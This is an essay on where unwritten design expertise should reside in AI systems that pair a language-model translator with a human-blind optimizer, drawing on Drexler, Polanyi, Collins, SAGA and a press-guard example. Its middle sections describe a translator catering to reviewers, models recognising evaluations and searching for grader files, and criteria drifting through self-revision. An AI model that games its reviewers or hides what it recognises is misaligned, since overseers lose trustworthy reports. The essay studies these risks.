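# Where tacit design knowledge should reside in a translator-solver AI system

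## The translator, the solver and the knowledge designers cannot write down

A translator-solver system is an AI system that divides design work between two components. The translator is a language model that turns a person's request in ordinary language into a formal problem, a step called formalization, and then explains the result to them. The solver is a powerful optimizer that receives only formal problems, such as a set of equations with a quantity to minimize, and returns designs or proofs. In the version that interests AI safety researchers, the solver is also human-blind, meaning that its developers build and train it to have no usable model of human minds or behavior.

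Good design depends on a lot of knowledge that designers find hard to put into words. Much of it is about people, such as how they hold a tool, how long they will wait, which warnings they ignore, and how they get hurt. The finished object will work only if this knowledge enters the system somewhere. It can reside in the translator, in the stored scoring rules the solver uses to evaluate designs, or in the people who review the design at the end. The choice affects safety as well as quality, because a human-blind solver is meant to lack knowledge about people.

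### Drexler's plan for AI engineering

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out an early and detailed plan for such a system in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He assumed that AI systems can already improve other AI systems, that nobody can read what these systems contain, that commercial pressure ensures people use them anyway, and that no full solution to controlling superintelligent agents is ready. As an interim measure, he proposed separating learning ability from knowledge. Developers would first have an AI produce the most compact program that can still learn well ("MDL" stands for minimum description length). This program would leave out vocabulary and history, which take up space, and it could not deduce them, since reasoning alone cannot produce a Chinese dictionary. Developers would then teach each copy of the program one narrow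 subject from a curriculum they have audited, and start every task from the same saved state so that the copy carries nothing over from earlier tasks.

In an appendix, Drexler combined such specialists into something like an engineering department. He gave no worked example, so suppose a factory engineer wants a guard to keep operators' hands out of a machine press.

The engineer deals only with the chat-and-sketch bot, which handles the vocabulary and diagrams of one engineering field and the user's language and preference settings. The engineer describes the press and sketches where the operator stands, and the bot asks about whatever is missing. Their conversation produces annotated drawings and a table of performance criteria. The specification generator turns these into a formal and, in Drexler's words, "essentially physical" description of the task. For the press, this might include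 the frame's geometry, the ram's speed and stopping time, and a volume that no object of certain dimensions may enter while the ram moves down, without any need to mention hands.

A specification explainer works in the opposite direction, converting physical descriptions into a form that the bot can show to a user. It is needed even before a design exists, because the specification generator may flag a requirement as ambiguous, inconsistent with another, or impossible to satisfy, and the engineer needs to know.

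Once the specification is in order, design generators propose candidate guards. They can start from earlier solutions, which a design searcher finds in the catalog. Design evaluators then test each candidate and score it against the physical constraints and performance criteria. If a test needs physical modeling, such as checking whether the panel will hold when a broken die strikes it, the evaluators use a simulation server. Generation and evaluation alternate until a candidate scores well enough. The evaluators also sometimes pass a design to the curator, which stores and indexes those that meet its criteria for novelty and performance. The catalog lets the system accumulate experience even though each specialist begins every job afresh. Drexler compared its contents to a growing set of provisional if-then rules for engineering. The best guard then goes back through the explainer and the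 bot to the engineer, who accepts it or asks for changes.

The translator consists of the bot, the specification generator and the explainer, and the solver consists of the generators, the searcher and the evaluators. The simulation server, the catalog and the criteria that the evaluators apply belong to the objective library, the store of scoring functions, constraints, simulators and past designs from which the system assembles its formal problems. Drexler located the system's engineering competence in its inner components. His diagram has no box for a reviewer, a human expert who accepts or rejects a finished design. The only people in it are the "human users" at the top, and a user who commissions a press guard may or may not be able to judge one.

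Drexler did not offer the plan as a guarantee. He conceded that when a curriculum includes samples of informal knowledge about the world, it can be very hard to tell what else a capable learner might infer from them. He also warned that safe components can combine into an unsafe system.

### Why keep the solver ignorant of people

A human model is a representation that a system can use to predict what people will do, think or approve of. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives the reasons for keeping one out of a powerful system. The main ones are that a system that can predict its inspectors' approval can win it without meeting the need, that a good model of people makes them much easier to manipulate, and that programming errors are likely to do more damage in a system whose knowledge is about people. A solver that works only with loads, clearances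 and stopping times has little knowledge of people to exploit. If it fails, it should produce a bad design with the kinds of faults engineers know how to look for.

Kumar and Garrabrant also wrote in the essay that, without human models, either humans alone or systems that do not model humans must turn useful tasks into well-specified, human-independent ones. A translator-solver system strains this condition because its translator is a language model that converses with users to find out what they want. The system thus keeps a human model in one of its halves, and its safety depends on how little of that model crosses the interface. The difficulty is worst for objects that people use, such as a press guard or the essay's example of a mass transit system. Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that anyone can even specify the transit task without modeling passengers to some degree.

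### The nearest working relatives

Today's strongest AI systems are general language models, not human-blind solvers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) notes that the same two models top a separate capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. Their abilities do not follow Drexler's division between translator and solver. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Artificial Analysis's tests of robotics and agentic scientific work, and it also leads a test of building interactive 3D scenes that humans grade. Doing well on the 3D test requires a fair idea of what people like.

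Drexler moves in a related direction in his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He still favors systems of many specialized components, which he regards as now dominant, and models that stay frozen while they work. But he puts less weight on what each component does not know and more on the structure around it: bounded tasks, critics and competitors with opposed roles, and humans who choose among the plans.

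AlphaProof is a partial precedent for the solver. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2025) describes how it learned by trial and reward to find proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A solver should return outputs of this kind. But working in a formal language does not make a system human-blind, because, as Kumar and Garrabrant observed, even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who devised them.

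The most similar systems in daily use pair a language model with a conventional optimizer. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and describes the language model's role as that of "translator and orchestrator". The model writes a mathematical program and passes it to an external solver, which can certify that its answer is optimal if the program describes the right problem. Often the program describes the wrong problem. The most common formulation errors in the survey are missing or incorrect constraints, especially those that depend on implicit knowledge of the domain. The survey's scores come from models that newer ones have since overtaken, but this type of error has less to do with the strength of the model than one might expect, because it is hard to infer a constraint from a request that doesn't mention it.

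*Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) describes a translator-solver pair for choosing robot parts. GPT-5.5 receives the requirements and a list of the properties recorded in a parts catalog, then drafts an explicit engineering model made up of equations, compatibility rules and objectives. A human designer corrects the draft, directly or by asking the language model for changes. An ordinary constraint optimizer then searches the catalog, which allows more than 77 billion combinations for the paper's small quadcopter. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-5.5 pick the parts directly. Of 30 such designs, 23 broke at least one constraint of the finished engineering model, and the other seven could not be fully checked because the catalog lacked some property of the chosen parts. The comparison puts the language model at some disadvantage,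 since it never received those constraints. But designers who give a request to an AI system usually haven't stated most of their constraints either.

The human corrections mattered a good deal. For a second robot, which follows a line on the floor, the team solved an early version of its model to optimality and got 43 designs. Under the final version, which included more cautious constants and adjustments from physical observation, 19 of those designs were infeasible and each of the other 24 could be improved on. The optimizer worked correctly both times, but its guarantees, as Wilhelm and colleagues stress, apply to the model it receives and not directly to the physical robot.

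A constraint optimizer of this sort is human-blind in a trivial way, because it contains no knowledge of anything. Drexler's solver would be a very capable learner from which knowledge about humans is deliberately withheld, and nobody has yet shown that a system that strong can be kept without that knowledge. The existing translator-solver pairs do show where design knowledge gets lost between the request and the formal problem.

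### Tacit knowledge

Knowledge that goes missing in this way is called tacit, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." In Polanyi's standard example, a cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even hold a false theory of it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains this by a difference in attention. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts, which she knows only through what they achieve together. Recognition works similarly. Most people can pick out an acquaintance at a glance, yet any description they gave would also fit many strangers. Medical students can memorize the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still have to learn at the bedside what the disease looks like.

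Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be partly analysed. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, which helps in training. But he held that such studies are always incomplete, because the learner must also discover the knack of combining the movements. He also argued that a teacher's words succeed only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to understand them, and that the pupil then knows something the teacher never managed to say. How much an expert must spell out therefore depends on the recipient, and differs between a language model trained on a wide range of text and an optimizer that accepts only equations.

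In design, tacit knowledge is knowledge that experts use reliably but cannot fully state. This definition covers several different situations, which the sociologist Harry Collins separates in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that someone else needs to hear it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences" and reports that much of what the builders of a new type of laser knew, in his first study, was relational. In design, for example, an experienced drone builder sizes a motor by the power it can sustain, not its peak power, and may never think to say so. The direct designs in the robot study ran into this difficulty because many of the motors that GPT-5.5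 chose had no sustained-power figure in the catalog, and a peak figure cannot be used in its place.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. A toolmaker who fits a sliding guard by hand can feel when it runs freely without rattling, but would struggle to state the clearance or force that produces this feeling. Someone with instruments could measure both. Collins therefore holds that people can in principle make somatic knowledge explicit, as they can relational knowledge.

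Collective tacit knowledge is different because it resides in a group's way of life, and a person acquires it by taking part. Collins's examples include the rules of language and the work of a master baker. He argues that engineers can mechanize much of the baking, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. In machine design, the corresponding judgment is how much inconvenience a safety device can cause the operators in a given workshop before removing it seems sensible to them. Collins holds that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that a future scientific explanation of social life could change this. More recently, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that language models can recover some tacit knowledge from records of what experts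 do and write it out as steps for novices.

The three kinds mostly occur together, and Collins notes that they feel alike to the person trying to acquire them. This makes it hard to decide where in an AI system the knowledge should go. When an expert says "I just know that this guard is wrong", one good question may be enough to get a usable rule, or the judgment may rest on twenty years in press shops that the expert can't put into words, whatever the question.

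### The press guard in numbers

The press is a running example with invented figures. Without a guard, it would cause 100 hand injuries per million cycles. The solver has found two guards. Guard A stops 99% of these injuries when it is in place and adds 4 seconds to each cycle. Guard B stops 95% and adds half a second.

If operators always use the guard, A leaves 1 injury per million cycles and B leaves 5, so a solver that minimizes injuries will choose A. People who know press shops would object that operators remove slow guards. Suppose A is off for 30% of cycles and B for 2%, and unguarded cycles cause 100 injuries per million. The total per million cycles is then 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 1 = 30.7 injuries with guard A and 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 5 = 6.9 with guard B.

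| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Time added per cycle | 4 s | 0.5 s |
| Injuries stopped when in place | 99% | 95% |
| Injuries per million cycles, guard always used | 1 | 5 |
| Share of cycles with the guard off | 30% | 2% |
| Injuries per million cycles, with removals | 30.7 | 6.9 |

Operators remove guards that make them wait, which reverses the ranking by a wide margin. A guard that stops a fraction *e* of injuries and is off for a fraction *r* of cycles leaves 100 × (1 − *e*(1 − *r*)) injuries per million cycles. Guard B leaves 6.9, so guard A would leave fewer only if operators removed it on fewer than about 6% of cycles. They have a strong reason to remove it more often, since over a million cycles guard A adds roughly 1,100 hours of waiting and guard B about 140.

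The solver chose A because it scored designs by injuries with the guard in place. That score is a proxy objective, a computable stand-in for what the designer wants that can diverge from it under optimization. A better solver would not help. With more room to search, it might well find a guard that stops 99.9% of injuries but takes ten seconds, which would score higher even though workers would leave it off more often. Adding production speed to the score might happen to favor B, but only because B allows faster production, and a small change in the weights could bring A back.

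The example's figures are invented, but the behavior is well documented. For *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. Respondents estimated that workers bypass the safeguards, temporarily or permanently, on 27.2% of machines, and on 39.6% in wood and metal processing. Workers usually do this when a safeguard slows, impedes or prevents a task. About 45% of respondents said that workers often or permanently defeat movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which people generally find less of a hindrance. These estimates come from volunteers and count machines, while the example counts cycles, so they support the direction of the effect but cannot confirm the 30% and the 2%.

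The survey also shows why only part of the expert's knowledge is easy to pass on. "Operators remove slow guards" is articulable, meaning that someone can state it in words well enough for another reader, human or AI, to apply. In Collins's terms it was relational, and it stopped being tacit once somebody said it. But how slow a guard can be before operators remove it varies between workshops. DGUV puts the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 33% where managers tolerate the practice, at least under certain circumstances, and at 22.9% where they do not. A safety engineer who walks through a plant and predicts which guards will stay on is relying on knowledge of local custom, which is much closer to collective knowledge.

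### Three places for the knowledge

Few authors have asked in these terms where such knowledge should reside. The three positions below are reconstructed from several literatures that seldom cite one another, including AI safety, mathematical optimization, the sociology of expertise and the safety of machinery. Each position can be stated as a way of getting guard B.

The first option puts the knowledge in the translator. A language model that has learned from what people have written about press shops would ask how fast the line runs and who works on it. It would then add a requirement to the formal problem, for instance that the guard may slow each cycle by no more than one second, without giving the solver the reason for it.

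The second option is to put the tacit knowledge in the objective library. Engineers would store a function, fitted to records of guards already in service, that credits a guard with less protection as its delay grows. Every later press problem would include this function, regardless of who made the request or how the conversation went. The solver would still receive only a curve, but the curve would now summarize how people behave, and it is debatable whether that makes it a small human model.

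The third option leaves the knowledge with the reviewers. The solver returns guard A. A safety engineer who has seen such guards leaning against the wall rejects it, and the system tries again. Nobody has to be able to write down the rule, but the reviewer has to be present and notice the problem.

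## The case for the translator

A language model that communicates with engineers already needs a lot of knowledge about people. It has to interpret vague requests, infer what the person left out, and explain the result in terms they can follow. If developers put further design expertise into that model, they add knowledge about people to a component that has plenty of it, and the solver can keep working only with equations. The model probably contains much of this expertise already, since its training text includes handbooks, safety standards, accident reports and years of complaints that engineers have shared online.

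In Polanyi's terms, a language model is a far better pupil than a solver because it needs much less spelled out. If someone asks for a kettle that a frail person can pour safely, a solver cannot use the request as written. A language model can translate it into a weight limit for the full kettle, a range of handle diameters and a maximum turning force at the wrist. The solver can then work with these constraints without needing a representation of frailty.

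A translator can also ask questions, which may bring out much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. But experts think of some requirements only when they see a design that violates them. A translator that reads the solver's results can treat each bad design as evidence of a missing requirement, add the requirement and try again.

### How SAGA revises its objectives

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) test this last ability in detail in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*. Their system, SAGA, designs molecules, materials and chemical processes. In this field, candidates can score well on proxy objectives even though an expert would reject them. Scientists usually deal with this by adjusting the scores by hand after each round. SAGA addresses the problem by having language models do much of the adjusting.

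A run begins with a goal in ordinary language. The scientists can add initial candidates, their own scoring functions, and a written brief with background and requirements. Four modules then run in turn.

The planner reads the goal and the brief and proposes objectives. Each has a description of what to measure and a direction, such as "maximize", and may have a weight. Some objectives are filters, which a candidate either passes or fails.

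The implementer turns each description into a program. It first looks for an existing scoring function that measures the same thing. If there is none, it searches the web for methods and software, writes the code and tests it on sample candidates. When it finds no reliable way to compute an objective, it reports this to the planner, which must propose something else. A requirement that no program can check therefore never reaches the optimizer, which Du and colleagues name as a limitation.

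The optimizer generates candidates, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. The analyzer then reviews the scores over time and writes code to inspect individual candidates for faults that the current scores don't measure. Its report ends with recommendations, which go back to the planner for the next round unless the analyzer decides the run can stop.

The planner, implementer and analyzer together act as a translator, and the optimizer acts as a solver. The match is loose in the antibiotic study, where the optimizer is itself a language model that proposes new molecules by recombining good ones. It is closer in two other studies, where the optimizers are a genetic algorithm that searches for nanobodies and a reinforcement learning agent that designs chemical plants, which it represents as matrices.

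A run can use one of three modes, which differ in how much experts intervene. In co-pilot mode, they review and revise the planner's objectives and the analyzer's reports. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the reports. In autopilot mode, nobody intervenes once the run has started.

### What SAGA added to the antibiotic search

For the antibiotic study, the scientists supplied five initial scores: predicted activity against bacteria, novelty, toxicity, the absence of familiar antibiotic structures, and similarity to a commercially available compound. Their brief also asked for drug-likeness, the general chemical properties of molecules that work as medicines, but none of the five scores measured it, and the optimizer could not use a requirement written in plain English. When Du and colleagues ran the optimizer alone, it over-optimized predicted activity and the candidates' drug-likeness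 suffered.

With the other modules switched on, the candidates kept their high predicted activity and became more drug-like. Du and colleagues reproduce parts of an autopilot run. After the first round, the analyzer reported that more active molecules tended to be less drug-like, with a correlation of −0.37. It also found that 80% of the highly active molecules contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings. The body tends to break down both groups quickly, so a molecule that contains them might kill bacteria in a dish but do little in a patient.

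The planner responded with a metabolic-stability score that starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for each primary aliphatic amine, 0.12 for each morpholine ring, 0.18 for each unprotected phenol and 0.10 for each aliphatic aldehyde or ketone, with a floor of zero. A molecule with two primary aliphatic amines and one morpholine ring would get 1 − 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.58. Experts later examined the score and confirmed that it was correct.

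The brief called only for avoiding "problematic substructures". The language models identified the ones a medicinal chemist would worry about here and expressed that knowledge as a few subtractions that any solver can apply. When Du and colleagues gave the objectives from autopilot to REINVENT4, a conventional molecule generator, its results improved too.

The chemical-plant study provides a simpler example. The researchers first trained the reinforcement learning agent to separate butanol from water with product purity as its only goal. It succeeded, but some of its plants included equipment that contributed nothing, because the score didn't penalize waste. SAGA proposed objectives such as process complexity and material efficiency, and the plants became cheaper while purity stayed high. Any process engineer could have named these objectives, but somebody has to remember to do it each time.

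The team also tested 28 antibiotic candidates on *E. coli*, together with a substance that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. At 128 micrograms per milliliter, four of the compounds inhibited growth by more than 80%. The most potent stopped growth at 16 micrograms per milliliter, but only compound 8, which needed 128, showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. Compound 8 is structurally unlike known antibiotics, and Du and colleagues regard it as a starting point whose potency and ability to enter bacteria still need work.

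Human judgment played a larger part in these laboratory results than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title suggests. The 28 compounds were close relatives of SAGA's molecules, available from two suppliers. Before the lab tests, experts picked them by hand from the candidates that passed the computed checks.

### Three nanobodies and a helix

Nanobodies are small antibody fragments. Du and colleagues used SAGA to design some that bind to PD-L1, a protein that tumors exploit to evade the immune system. Researchers can compute many measures of whether a design will bind, but they are unreliable and nobody knows in advance how to weight them. Specialists find workable combinations largely by trial and error.

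The team tested 24 designs, and three bound to the target, with dissociation constants between 300 and 400 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding). No individual measure separated the binders from the other designs with statistical significance, but the composite score that SAGA had assembled did (p = 0.03). That p-value is based on only three binders, and another batch could easily change it. If the result holds up, though, SAGA's weighting contains some of the judgment that specialists acquire by trial and error.

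The logs of these runs also give some idea of where one design rule came from. After the first round, the predicted structure of one loop in the nanobodies was uncertain. In the co-pilot log, a human expert proposed that the loop must contain a well-formed helix. In the semi-pilot log, the expert asked only for the loop to be refined, and the planner introduced the helix rule. The autopilot log has no such rule. One of the three binders has a predicted helix in that loop, which is an unusual shape for it.

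In the semi-pilot log, the translator appears to turn a general complaint into an exact constraint, as its advocates hope it will. But the system may not have arrived at the constraint independently, because the planner's rule has the same name as the expert's rule in the co-pilot log and almost the same thresholds. Both rules require at least nine helical residues, seven of them in a row.

### How much did the experts matter?

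In the antibiotic study, the three modes performed about equally well. Du and colleagues attribute this to all three converging on the same types of objective. For example, a standard measure of drug-likeness appeared in the first round of every mode. Objectives added later did not obviously improve the share of molecules that passed the final checks. Autopilot also matched the other modes on all five measures in a search for superhard materials. In the chemical-plant study, some results varied more when people were less involved.

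The comparison cannot show that the experts were unnecessary, because every mode started with the same goal, brief and initial scores, and chemists had set the thresholds for passing. The modes differ only in what experts add during a run, which in the published antibiotic logs is a sentence or two. One scientist looked at the top ten molecules and asked for a standard score for ease of synthesis. Another asked for more antibacterial activity. Such remarks could hardly make a large difference when the brief was already detailed.

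The final checks would also miss some of the differences that matter here, because their eleven computed measures do not include metabolic stability. Autopilot's most interesting contribution could therefore improve the scores only indirectly, as could any chemist's remark that improved a molecule in a way the measures do not cover. The laboratory results cannot settle the matter either, because one batch of compounds came only from co-pilot runs and the other mixed all three modes.

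The comparison does support the narrower claim that language models can do much of the later adjustment themselves once experts have written a good brief and supplied sensible starting scores. SAGA ran on models from 2025, and current ones presumably handle this adjustment better. To find out how much the brief contributed, someone would need to repeat the study with a one-line brief, such as "design a new antibiotic", and have experts who never saw the scores judge the molecules.

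### A motor-design system that asks first

SAGA identifies what is missing from its objectives by examining bad results. *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization Using an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach* (Han, Yang and Kang, 2026) describes a system that tries to get this information from the engineer before the search begins. The system designs electric motors with permanent magnets inside the rotor. A language model called the problem-definition agent, with access to a motor-design textbook, leads the engineer through five decisions: what to optimize, which part of the motor to change, which dimensions to vary, what limits to respect, and how many sample designs to generate.

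At each step, the system retrieves relevant passages from the book, lists options and explains what each would mean in practice. The engineer can accept, modify or replace a suggestion. This guides junior engineers and lets senior ones quickly overrule the defaults. The confirmed answers go into an "optimization card", a machine-readable record that all later stages use. The engineer can inspect and correct the card before any simulation runs.

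A card like this suits a human-blind solver well. The conversation may cover the customer's habits and the engineer's worries, but the translator passes the solver only a list of dimensions, limits and quantities to minimize. The card is also short enough for a person to read, whereas nobody can read all the information about motors stored in a language model.

Han and colleagues tested how much the textbook helps by asking a model 90 questions based on it. They used GPT-oss 20B, a fairly small model that a company can run on its own computers to keep its designs confidential. Access to the book raised the model's accuracy from 43% to 77% on calculations and from 47% to 80% on concepts. Without the book, it gave 10.5 volts for a quantity that is 241.2 volts in one of the book's worked examples. It also got the physics backwards when it explained one source of the motor's torque, but the explanation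 was fluent and a non-expert would have trouble faulting it.

### Textbooks and the shop floor

These questions all came from the book the system could consult, so the improvement shows that the model can find and use a passage, but not that it can design a motor. One of the commercial models tested, Gemini-2.5-flash, even did worse on the conceptual questions with the textbook than without it, because it kept to the retrieved passage and left out information from its training.

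Critics of the translator can also argue that experienced designers rely on much that no book contains, such as which supplier's castings tend to warp, or which adjustment the fitters skip when they are in a hurry. A model trained on text has at best a general version of this knowledge. The successes so far also come from physics, chemistry and biology. Neither SAGA's studies nor the motor depends on how people behave, so they provide only indirect evidence about the knowledge a human-blind solver most needs from the translator.

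The best argument for the translator is that it can identify what to ask without having the answer. The literature on machine safety may not show how long operators in a given workshop will tolerate waiting, but it does show that their patience matters. A model that has learned from this literature can ask someone who works there. The model contributes general knowledge, and the person adds local knowledge that they may never have thought of as a requirement. Companies could also let the translator read maintenance records and incident reports, from which language models can recover some of what experts leave unsaid.

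This works only if the person in the conversation has the local knowledge. A purchasing manager who orders a machine for a plant two hundred miles away will also answer the question about operators, perhaps confidently, and the translator may have no way to tell that the answer is a guess. Some local knowledge may also be impossible to draw out through questions, and how much of it people can put into words needs to be measured.

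### An expert translator can cater to its reviewers

A translator decides what the solver will work on and explains the result, so one with deep knowledge of both the domain and the people who judge its work has a lot of power. If its developers train it on users' approval, it may learn to choose requirements that lead to impressive-looking designs, and to describe those designs in whatever way the reviewer finds reassuring. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about systems that win approval without meeting the need, and the translator, which was supposed to contain this problem, would then have it too. More expertise makes the problem worse, since an expert knows which weaknesses a reviewer is likely to miss.

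SAGA has the means to do this, although nothing suggests that it misused them. In one antibiotic log, the analyzer reported to the scientists that 6.7% of the candidates met all quality criteria. The analyzer had created those criteria itself, so the scientists were reading about the system's progress on a scale that the system had chosen.

There is good evidence that recent models reason about the people and programs that assess them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical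 report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports behavior that comes closer to catering to the tester than suspecting a test does. Models under test reasoned explicitly about "what the grader wants" and searched for files with names like "grader.py". All this evidence comes from evaluations of AI models, which differ from engineering reviews. Still, to tailor a press guard or a motor to its reviewer, a translator would need much the same ability to work out who is judging and what they are looking for.

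Reading the translator's explanations more carefully may not help much. Claude Opus 4.6 usually recognized AISI's evaluations, but IAPS reports that the model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. If a model rarely mentions that it has recognized a test, its explanations might also omit that it has recognized a reviewer's preferences.

Defenders of the translator can answer that this is a design problem. The developers could keep the reviewer's identity and past decisions from the translator, and stop training it on whether reviewers accept its work. They could also divide its job, as Drexler did, so that one component chats with the user and another writes the specification. A separate model that has seen only the card and the finished design could write the explanation, which would make it harder for one model to control both the specification and the explanation. These measures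 would reduce the translator's opportunities to tailor its work, but it would still be able to do so. Some of them would also lead it to ask worse questions, because it would know less about the people it works with.

### When the translator joins the optimizer

Even an honest translator causes difficulty if it rewrites the objectives after seeing the results. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, writes SAGA's structure as one optimization problem nested inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

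choose λ to minimize Φ(λ, x(λ)), where x(λ) is the design x that minimizes Ψ(x, λ).

The solver handles the inner problem, searching for the design *x* with the best score Ψ under criteria and weights λ that it cannot change. The translator handles the outer problem. It tries different values of λ, looks at the resulting designs and keeps the criteria whose designs do best on a broader evaluation Φ, such as a laboratory experiment, a detailed simulation or an expert's opinion.

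The translator and solver together optimize Φ, even though the solver has no access to it. Suppose Φ is a reviewer's approval and the translator goes through fifty rounds. The solver still has no information about people, but the final design is the one out of fifty that the reviewer liked best, and the solver's power has gone into producing strong candidates for the reviewer to choose from. Keeping the solver human-blind does not make the combined system human-blind if the translator carries human reactions back into the objectives.

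Dong notes that a system that revises its own criteria creates auditability and safety problems that optimization theory doesn't cover. The criteria can also drift from what the user asked for. For SAGA's search for magnets with low supply-chain risk, the scientists specified an index of how concentrated each element's supply is. By the third round, the semi-pilot version had introduced a different index that penalizes rare-earth elements directly. Du and colleagues think the new index may be the better measure, and they may well be right, but the measure of success had changed partway through the run.

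One remedy is to restrict what the translator may revise. The motor-design system has a revision loop restricted in this way. In one trial, only 28% of the first 100 sample geometries were physically workable. A language model identified which dimensions were causing the failures and narrowed their ranges, and after three rounds the share had risen to 84%. The model left the engineer's objective and constraints alone, so its revisions made the search more efficient without changing what counts as a good motor.

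Restricting SAGA in the same way would make it safer but remove most of what made it useful, because the metabolic-stability score changed what counted as a good molecule. A compromise is to let the translator propose such changes but keep the final evaluation out of its reach. Du and colleagues did this in part. SAGA stores every set of objectives along with the code and reports, so someone can trace how the goal evolved, and it had no access to the eleven final measures during a run. But those measures included the standard drug-likeness score, which the brief had pointed toward and all three modes had adopted as an objective. Hiding a test offers limited protection when the system can guess what is on it, so an independent audit would need a judge whose standards the translator has neither learned nor optimized against.

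### The press guard with an expert translator

Suppose the engineer who needs the press guard works with a translator of this kind. It asks what to minimize, which parts of the press can change, how fast the line runs, and what the operators do when a guard slows them down. The last question reveals something the engineer hadn't thought to mention: the previous guard sat unused behind the press most of the time. The translator therefore adds a line to the card limiting the extra time per cycle to one second. This rules out guard A, which adds four seconds, so the solver returns guard B, which on the earlier figures leaves less than a quarter as many injuries as guard A. The whole gain depends on that limit. If the engineer were new to the plant and agreed to five seconds because it sounded reasonable, the solver would go back to guard A. And if the engineer disliked guard B because it stops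 only 95% of injuries on paper, a translator that sought approval could relax the limit and offer guard A, which the engineer would accept because it stops 99% on paper.

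## The case for the solver's objective libraries

The engineer in the press example got guard B because the card included a one-second limit. That limit came from a single conversation, so the next person to order a guard would need a translator that asked the same question, and would have to know the answer. An objective library removes this dependence because its rules apply to every order. A purchasing manager two hundred miles from the plant could then order a press without guessing how its operators behave.

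### Where the engineering happens

Drexler held an early version of this position. His plan puts the engineering competence in the generators, evaluators and catalog, and none in the components that deal with users. Even if the chat-and-sketch bot were wrong about the strength of steel, the evaluators would reject a guard that broke in simulation. He modeled the arrangement on engineering organizations, where teams divide a system's requirements into requirements for its parts and pass these to specialists in fields such as optics or structures. The specialists exchange technical descriptions and can do good work without meeting the customer.

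The audited curricula, which Drexler called knowledge metering, limit what each specialist learns. A specialist in panel strength might study mechanics and materials but no accident reports. Developers can then compress the specialist again so that it keeps only what its task requires, and they can remove its ability to learn.

Restarting a specialist between tasks keeps it from retaining what it might learn on the job. A specification for a guard may reveal something about the factory and its workers, and a specialist that remembered thousands of specifications might infer a lot about people. Only the catalog carries experience from one job to the next, and Drexler suggested storing its designs in a compact, general form. For instance, it might hold a hinged panel with adjustable width and thickness instead of the drawings for one customer's guard. This removes incidental information about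 the original job and makes the design easier to reuse.

Drexler's warning about combining safe components still applies, since engineering teams and market economies already get broad abilities from narrow specialists. He also pointed out that circuit design and strategic planning both involve working backward from a goal to the means, with no sharp boundary between them. A system could therefore follow his template and still be dangerous.

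Drexler left open which safeguards work independently, so that their protection multiplies, and which would fail together. The restarts and the curator may well fail together. If the curator selects designs only for novelty and performance, the catalog could gradually fill with guards that reflect what workers will tolerate. Restarting the specialists would not remove that information, because every fresh copy can search the same catalog.

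### Four ways to store expertise

A hard constraint rejects any design that violates it. The US rules for mechanical power presses, which appear in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, contain a simple one for light curtains. These devices stop the press when a hand interrupts a beam. The distance from the curtain to the dies must be greater than

D = 63 inches per second × T,

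where T is the press's stopping time and 63 inches per second is an assumed hand speed. If a press takes 0.25 seconds to stop, the curtain must be more than 15.75 inches away. The solver cannot give up any of that distance for a lower cost or a faster cycle. Nor does it need to know anything about hands, since the hand speed reaches it as a number.

A penalty term makes a design's score worse without ruling the design out. The solver minimizes *f*(*x*) + λ*g*(*x*), where *f* measures the main objective, *g* measures the unwanted feature and the weight λ sets how much that feature matters. Suppose *f* is the number of injuries per million cycles with the guard in place and *g* is the delay in seconds. Guard A then scores 1 + 4λ and guard B scores 5 + 0.5λ, so B has the lower score only if λ is above about 1.14. The solver therefore picks guard A when λ is 1 and guard B when it is 1.5. Most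 safety engineers know that delay matters, but few could say which of those weights is right.

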